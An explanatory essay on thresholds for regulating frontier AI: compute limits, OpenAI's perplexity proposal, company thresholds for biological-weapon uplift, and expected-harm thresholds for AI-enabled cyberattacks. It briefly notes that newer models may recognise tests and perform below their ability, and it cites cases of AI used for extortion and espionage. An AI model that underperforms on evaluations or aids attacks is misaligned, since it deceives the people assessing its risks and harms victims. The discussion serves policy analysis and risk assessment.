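The revenue test exempts small companies from California's heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still be exempt.

Nobody could have derived 10^25 or 10^26 from an estimate of harm, because the risk from models at different amounts of compute is highly uncertain, as Heim and Koessler note. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered the largest models then on the market, while the American threshold of 10^26 covered no known model.

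### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler base their case on *scaling laws*, the regular relationship researchers have found between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to have more abilities, some of which are dangerous if misused. The connection weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

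Supporters of a compute threshold defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins, but nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it is at least partly trained. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model. Developers can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so the threshold exempts developers with small budgets.

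*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that tests have another difficulty because more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet observed. Testers can only look for abilities that somebody has thought of. A compute threshold covers a large model whatever its dangers turn out to be.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold only as a first filter. A model above it gets closer scrutiny, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. When the threshold is only a filter, a false alarm means some extra paperwork and testing for a developer, which is a much lighter burden than a ban. A miss is still as serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested.

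### The case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Hooker (2024) questions whether bigger models are always better and whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones because developers have found better data and methods. She would prefer a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

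Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules and overlooks that regulators use compute thresholds only as an initial filter. A filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely, so this answers the complaint that compute can't. It is a weaker defense if the filter starts to let dangerous models through. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the connection between compute and risk over time, but they expect this to happen gradually, so the thresholds' usefulness depends largely on how fast it happens.

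The other dispute is about who benefits from compute thresholds. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill and questioned whether the cost and size of a training run should decide which models the state regulates. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responded that such thresholds were the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Without one, a legislator who wants to exempt university researchers needs another way to distinguish their models from OpenAI's.

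Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* considers the same small developers and reaches the opposite conclusion. Startups, universities and Chinese companies that American export controls cut off from the best chips have a strong incentive to get more out of each operation, and they often publish their methods. Policy researchers took up the argument again in 2026. The two positions are closer than they look. The threshold protects small developers by exempting models that are cheap to train, which is good policy as long as those models are fairly harmless. Newsom himself signed the 2025 law, which kept a compute threshold and added the revenue test.

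### Better methods lower the compute needed

If a developer can reach some level of ability with C operations today, and methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years the same ability takes

C / g^t

operations. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated from a decade of language models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In yearly terms this is a factor of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had risen to about 4. The table starts with an ability that takes 10^25 operations.

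| Improvement per year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 |

Training that required a thousand A100 chips running for a year at the start would require about 38 after three years in the middle row, and about 5 in the bottom row. A university department could afford either. After three years the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 27, even though the estimates of g look reasonably close, so a legislator who wanted to lower the threshold to match efficiency gains wouldn't know how far to lower it.

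Small developers may also gain less than the table implies. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help mainly in very large training runs. If they are right, the ability that took 10^25 operations does come to require fewer, but a developer with a few dozen chips can't count on the full reduction.

### Abilities that come from elsewhere

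Heim and Koessler recommended counting only *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated, because developers put far more compute into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. xAI reported in July 2025 that it had spent about as much compute on this stage for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training.

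California and the European Union include later training in the count, which now looks like the better choice but only partly solves the problem. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A developer could double the counted compute and improve a model far more than doubling it once would have.

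A model can also do better if its user lets it work longer on each question. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 1 per cent of attempts and a computer can check the answers. One hundred attempts then give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct solution, and 500 attempts give more than 99 per cent. The training compute is the same in all three cases. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, may use the extra computation more efficiently than repeated attempts do, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that outsiders can't tell how much more efficiently from OpenAI's published results for its first reasoning model, o1. For a regulator, this means that a model's abilities depend on how much its users spend.

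Developers can also use *distillation*, training a small model on the answers of a large one. If the large model took 10^26 operations and the small one takes 10^23, counting only the small model's operations leaves out most of the computation behind its abilities. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with this by also covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The AI Act counts computation used to generate artificial training data. That partly solves the problem, but an enforcer still has to find out where a small model's training data came from.

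### Whether to lower the line or raise it

Better methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Models above the threshold may turn out to be harmless, society may get better at defending itself, and as computation gets cheaper, the rules will apply to smaller and smaller companies.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. If legislators instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at one tenth of it, the number of new models above it each year would stay roughly constant.

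Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, that ability is just as dangerous when a model can acquire it with less compute, so the threshold should fall as methods improve. If they are worried about unknown abilities in models larger than any before, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest models. "Systemic risk" covers both worries, but a single threshold can't move in both directions.

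Under the AI Act, the Commission is expected to adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve, and to add other indicators where necessary. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that kept the 10^25 threshold and added two other compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose only if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Based on the last column of the table above, a model with the abilities of an early 10^25 model could fall below even the 10^23 threshold within three to seven years.

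The Commission's research service also published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote. It provides evidence for policymakers and doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. When the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission's power to designate individual models is probably a better remedy than a new threshold, because officials can use it for that model without bringing in hundreds of others, although they have to notice the model first.

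### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure one step further downstream than training compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor their models. On 30 November OpenAI followed with a broader statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations.

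A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that actually came next. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the *log-perplexity*. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model's uncertainty was on average close to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

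Pachocki reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. He says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A limit in that range would therefore rest on an extrapolation from one company's models and would not be tied to any identified harm.

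Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a new method predicts equally well with a twenty-seventh of the operations, the compute count falls but the perplexity stays the same. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a similar point in a personal capacity, calling perplexity much better than compute alone because AI research speeds up largely through gains in efficiency.

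A perplexity limit would miss most of the progress made after pre-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model is far more capable. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports, lists three others: perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, laboratories use different test sets and training data, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

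A model's prediction error can't fall to zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. The minimum is unknown, and it affects how much a given improvement means. If the minimum is 0.6, a model whose error falls from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the model has removed only a fifth.

### Comparing scores between companies

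Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 800 for each. The first company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports 0.80. The second divides it into 1,300 and reports 0.62, so its model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68 even though it is no better. David Manheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that this would happen to Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

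This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because developers can divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this when he published his company's score. Microsoft's newest base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of the model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because both companies use the same tokens. Other laboratories would need a shared set of texts that none of their models had been trained on.

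Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low score doesn't guarantee accuracy either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose one model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, and gives a wrong token a higher probability than the second correct one. Another model gives both correct tokens 0.60. The second model's best guess is right both times, but the first model has the lower log-perplexity, 0.46 against 0.51, because it was so confident about the first token.

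Developers now want a low score, but under a limit, a company close to the threshold would benefit from a slightly worse one. It could get this by stopping pre-training early and using the saved computation for reinforcement learning. The model might end up more capable than before while staying within the limit, which would be another example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and the company hasn't said which evaluations it means.

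### What OpenAI left open

Pachocki set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters's observation that he also did not specify the milestone for going beyond the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The statement of 30 November similarly says that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models, but it names no test. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

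The limits would also require other companies to join. Microsoft's score is a start, but Anthropic had not published one when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing one until mid-December because it had just gone public. He also noted that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities in any case.

OpenAI wants the limits to restrict how smart AI becomes "relative to people", and to loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. That decision can't be expressed as a perplexity score alone. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in a game and found that even fairly small language models did better. AI systems passed humans on this measure years before anyone proposed using it to limit them, so someone would still have to work out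 what a score of 0.7 means for people's ability to stay in control.

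## Biological weapons: thresholds on how much an AI model helps a novice

A developer can't tell from training compute or perplexity whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore have separate capability thresholds for this danger, based on what a person could do with the model's help. The companies can't test this by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so they judge from exams, written exercises and laboratory work with harmless stand-ins.

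### The thresholds of three companies

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. They replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one main threshold, "CBRN uplift level 1". In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for less destructive attacks.

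| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without a scarce specialist | AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
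| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a threat with no human involved | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

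The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds called CB-1, High and uplift level 1 slight variations on one idea, that a model should not significantly enable people with little scientific training to produce biological threats. It also noted that every company describes the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that none has defined the word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says a reader can't tell whether High means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, 10 would succeed on the first reading and all 100,000 on the second.

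The companies also differ from the law on how much harm counts. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

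OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must stop developing the model until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include filters that block dangerous requests and measures against theft of the model.

### The links between a test score and an attack

All these thresholds rest on the same causal claim, that a mass-casualty attack becomes more likely if a model helps a certain kind of person enough. That person must want to cause mass death, have the necessary knowledge, hands-on skill and materials, and escape detection long enough to carry out the attack.

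If the attacker has to succeed at each of these, the probabilities multiply. Suppose that among people who try, 50 per cent acquire the knowledge, 2 per cent of those have the skill, 10 per cent of those get the materials, and 40 per cent of those escape detection. Then 4 in 10,000 succeed. A model that taught everyone the theory would raise this to 8 in 10,000. One that raised the share with sufficient skill from 2 to 10 per cent would raise it to 20 in 10,000, even if it taught no theory. Intent mostly affects how many people try, and a model could increase that number by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up.

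Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a more detailed version of this calculation. They warn that it can underestimate the chance of an attack when the attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If there are two independent ways to get materials, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent.

The published measurements cover mainly the early links.

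| Link | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Many exams, on which models now often beat experts |
| Planning | A few small trials with written plans |
| Hands-on skill | One large randomized trial, with models from mid-2025 |
| Materials | Little; OpenAI has tested whether models can order them but has not published its methods |
| Intent | Nothing that a test of a model could show |
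| Carrying out an attack undetected | No specific test |

### Exams and written plans

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory problems. According to Anterola and colleagues, experts score about 22 per cent on it. GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent in 2024, GPT-5 about 41 per cent in 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52 per cent in April 2026. On an older set of essay questions about biological threats, the models have reached the ceiling, so scores no longer distinguish a new model from its predecessor.

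AI models beat experts in an exam in 2024, but that was not enough to create the danger. Written plans are a step closer to an attack than exam answers are. In 2023 the research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks, and it reported in January 2024 that plans made with an AI model were not significantly more viable than those made with only the internet.

Anthropic ran its own planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had judged that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, so the model was narrowly within the bound. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent, the factor would have been 2.9. With groups this small, a couple of unusually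 good or bad participants could produce that three-point difference.

An uplift factor also depends on how well people do without the model. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given a factor of only 4. If that group had scored 50 per cent, the factor could not have exceeded 2, however dangerous the model was. A company that sets its threshold as an uplift factor therefore also needs to fix the difficulty of the exercise.

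In another series of trials, which used written laboratory protocols, Anthropic measured a factor of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, both below the warning level of 2 that it had set. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these figures without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, and a model that recognised one might perform below its ability.

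### A trial in a real laboratory

A person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical ability of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off.

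Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of these formed the core series of steps. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
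|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Kept cells alive through the required rounds | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They were also too optimistic about the internet group, though that group did much better than expected at keeping cells alive, a skill many biologists think people can learn only from an experienced colleague.

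The models did seem to help people make progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded in the cell task about six days sooner. But participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text.

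The trial left out several of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But a determined attacker might work longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than a student paid by the hour. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

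### How much nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the comparison between the groups is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been higher than the internet group's.

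Hong and colleagues also calculated that a trial like theirs would find a significant difference only 36 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73 per cent of the time if it tripled them. A rough calculation, assuming the same success rate for the internet group, suggests that a trial would need about 440 people in each group to detect a doubling of the odds 90 per cent of the time.

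A null result from this trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed at these tasks, but poor evidence against a doubling, which some people would already call "significant" help.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the first interval by coincidence.) On this analysis, there is an 85 per cent chance that AI helped at all. Using the same model, they estimated that AI made completing all three tasks in the core sequence 1.32 times as likely. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples that chance.

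### Safeguards for a model that might be dangerous

Anthropic's first policy, written in 2023, relied on what the company calls "if-then" commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. In May 2025 Anthropic activated those safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model exceeded the level. It had not concluded that the model did. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, as High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

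This "cannot rule out" rule shifts the burden of proof. It makes sense when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and c their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are worth having if p is above 1 per cent. A test that lowers p from 30 to 5 per cent is informative but doesn't change the decision. To rule the danger out in this example, the company would have to get p below 1 per cent, and the small trials described above can't do that.

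Luca Righetti, later a co-author of the laboratory trial, made a related criticism of OpenAI in November 2024. The company had said that its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make such weapons, and he argued that its published tests didn't clearly establish this. Under the new rule, the company can't use weak tests to justify leaving safeguards off.

The false alarms mostly affect people who study diseases for good reasons. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask some of the same questions, and a filter can't identify the user. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that one version of their filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24 per cent. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 extra refusals a day. Anthropic lets trusted users apply for exemptions, which reduces the number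 of wrongful refusals but requires biologists to prove who they are.

A more basic objection is that the rule may never stop applying. If nobody has defined "significant" help, no test result can show that a model falls short of it. The Frontier Model Forum conceded in 2025 that it was unclear which combination of evidence would settle the question, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. A company could answer the objection by stating in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as a laboratory trial large enough to exclude an uplift factor above 1.5. None of the three frameworks contains such a commitment.

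Anthropic has also applied the rule more readily to the lower threshold than to the upper one. It described ruling out the upper threshold as "less clear" for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but did not treat either model as having crossed it. Treating the two thresholds differently is consistent if the upper one is much less likely to have been crossed or its safeguards are much more expensive. Since the company gives no probabilities, outsiders can't check whether that was its reasoning. OpenAI did apply the rule to one of its upper levels in August 2026, but for cyberattacks.

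### The decisions so far

| Date | Model | Company's decision on biology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as CB-1 (then CBRN-3), as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below uplift level 1 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CB-1 kept; CB-2 harder to rule out |
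| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | CB-1 kept; CB-2 not crossed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High kept |

Google DeepMind reached a different decision from the other two about a model of the same generation. This could be because Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful to would-be attackers, or because the company uses a different test. It looks for evidence that a model adds expected harm, while the other two acted because they couldn't rule out dangerous help. Google DeepMind does use "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower level but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

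The same is largely true elsewhere. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind likewise takes into account what other public models can do, so neither company's protection depends only on what its own model can do.

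### Anthropic rewrites its upper threshold

The wording of Anthropic's upper threshold has changed at least twice. In 2025, CBRN-4 described a model that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, CB-2 described one that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

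That month, Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Opus 4.7 that the threshold, read literally, covered Opus 4.7 and "many models already", because they gave significant help to people doing such work. The company said this reading did not match the risk it was worried about and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic (2026) revised it on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists.

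The new version is clearer about the causal claim. If scarce expertise stops such teams, a model removes that obstacle by replacing the specialist, not by speeding up the team's reading. But Anthropic rewrote the threshold after admitting that its own model met the old wording, and the new wording is harder to meet. An outsider can't easily tell whether the change corrected the threshold or relaxed it. It would help if Anthropic assessed its next few models under both versions and published the results.

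### Why there is no numerical limit yet

Anterola and colleagues looked for minimum thresholds that all three companies could share. They calculated expected harm for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biology is too limited to support a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Researchers can ask experts to estimate these quantities, but they can't check the estimates against past attacks.

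They do describe a possible limit. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage. A computer would then draw a random value from each range and multiply the values together, repeating this many times. A model would cross the limit if the 90th percentile of the resulting uplift factors exceeded a value chosen in advance, such as 2. With that value, a one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success would be enough, which makes this a numerical version of "cannot rule out". The improvement would also have to come at the stages where would-be attackers now mostly fail, so better exam scores alone would not count.

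The laboratory trial illustrates how strict this limit is, although it covered only a few laboratory tasks and not a whole attack. If the uncertainty around its estimate of 1.4 is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true factor is above 2. The trial would therefore have crossed the limit, even though newspapers could fairly report that it found no significant effect.

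Several measurements are missing before anyone could apply such a limit:

- estimates of how much models help at each stage, especially with obtaining materials and with practical work
- a test that covers the whole path to an attack, that today's models don't already pass, and that outside researchers accept
- an independent repetition of Anthropic's trials, which other researchers can't reproduce at present
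- any measure of help with the final stage, carrying out the attack

The first of these would come mostly from expert judgement, which overestimated AI's effect in the laboratory trial. Experts and skilled forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, but it fell slightly. Experts may also disagree about how long practical skill will remain an obstacle. Anterola and colleagues expect the practical barriers to weaken and want regulators to keep measuring them. They cite AI systems that watch laboratory work through smart glasses and give advice as it happens, which might teach what a written answer can't.

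More laboratory trials with people would be slow and expensive, but their results needn't depend on the few participants who finish. Hong and colleagues learned more from the 22 intermediate steps than from the nine successes. If researchers tested novices on those steps with each new generation of models, they could see whether the models were becoming more helpful long before many novices could complete the whole sequence.

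## Cyberattacks: capability thresholds derived from expected harm

If an AI threshold can be derived from expected harm in any field, it should be possible for cyberattacks. They happen every day, police, insurers and victims keep some record of the losses, and attackers already use AI. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody can calculate how much harm AI adds to them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites two Anthropic investigations of attacks that used AI. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

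### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend that a company or regulator first decide how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It would then estimate the level of ability at which a model would exceed that risk, and use the estimate to help set a capability threshold. The company would make its decisions mainly by testing whether a model has reached that threshold.

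Suppose a regulator accepts at most $1 billion of added damage a year from any one model. Experts estimate that a model that solves 10 per cent of a set of hacking exercises would add $0.4 billion, one that solves 20 per cent would add $1 billion, and one that solves 30 per cent would add $2.5 billion. The capability threshold is then 20 per cent. The calculation is the same as the one for the lake, with the share of exercises solved replacing milligrams of nitrogen.

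Aviation regulators compare estimated risk directly with a limit on catastrophic failures, which in America is one per billion flight hours. Koessler and her colleagues advise against basing decisions about AI on a direct comparison between each new model's estimated risk and the $1 billion at present, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers and about society's weak points.

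Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. If an estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers, an analyst who halves each one cuts the result by seven eighths, and each choice may look defensible on its own. One suggested remedy is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack. The temptation remains when experts use the estimates to set a capability threshold, but they can set the threshold before a particular product is waiting for release.

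Koessler and her colleagues would still let risk estimates inform decisions. If an estimate were high, a company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Estimates in a common unit would also make it possible to check whether a company's limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons are equally strict, which is impossible to tell just from both thresholds being called "High".

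They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. But in other industries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry.

### Expected harm with and without AI

Anterola and colleagues carry out such a calculation for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack they use

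expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They want to estimate how much this harm differs with and without AI. They start from $500 billion of harm a year without AI and divide it among ten kinds of attack, two of which appear in the table. The rows for AI assume that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026.

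| Kind of attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft by deceptive messages, without AI | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| Added by AI | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies, without AI | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Added by AI | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

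(In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.) Across all ten kinds of attack, AI adds $67.9 billion a year. About $49.7 billion of this comes from common crimes that need little or moderate skill, $18 billion from attacks on larger companies, and only $0.25 billion from the most sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure.

The AI rows include only new attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, ransomware against large companies would add $32 billion rather than $12 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI to find and repair weaknesses, which would reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

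### Measurements and guesses

Two of the inputs come from outside evidence. The $500 billion comes from a 2026 review by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and gave a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figure includes security spending but excludes stolen intellectual property. The 60 per cent success rate against large companies is Mythos Preview's result on a simulated network.

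All the other inputs are the paper's own priors, meaning judgements made without data to test them. They include how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack, how many attempts attackers make and how often they succeed, how many attempts AI adds, and how far each restriction on access would reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion.

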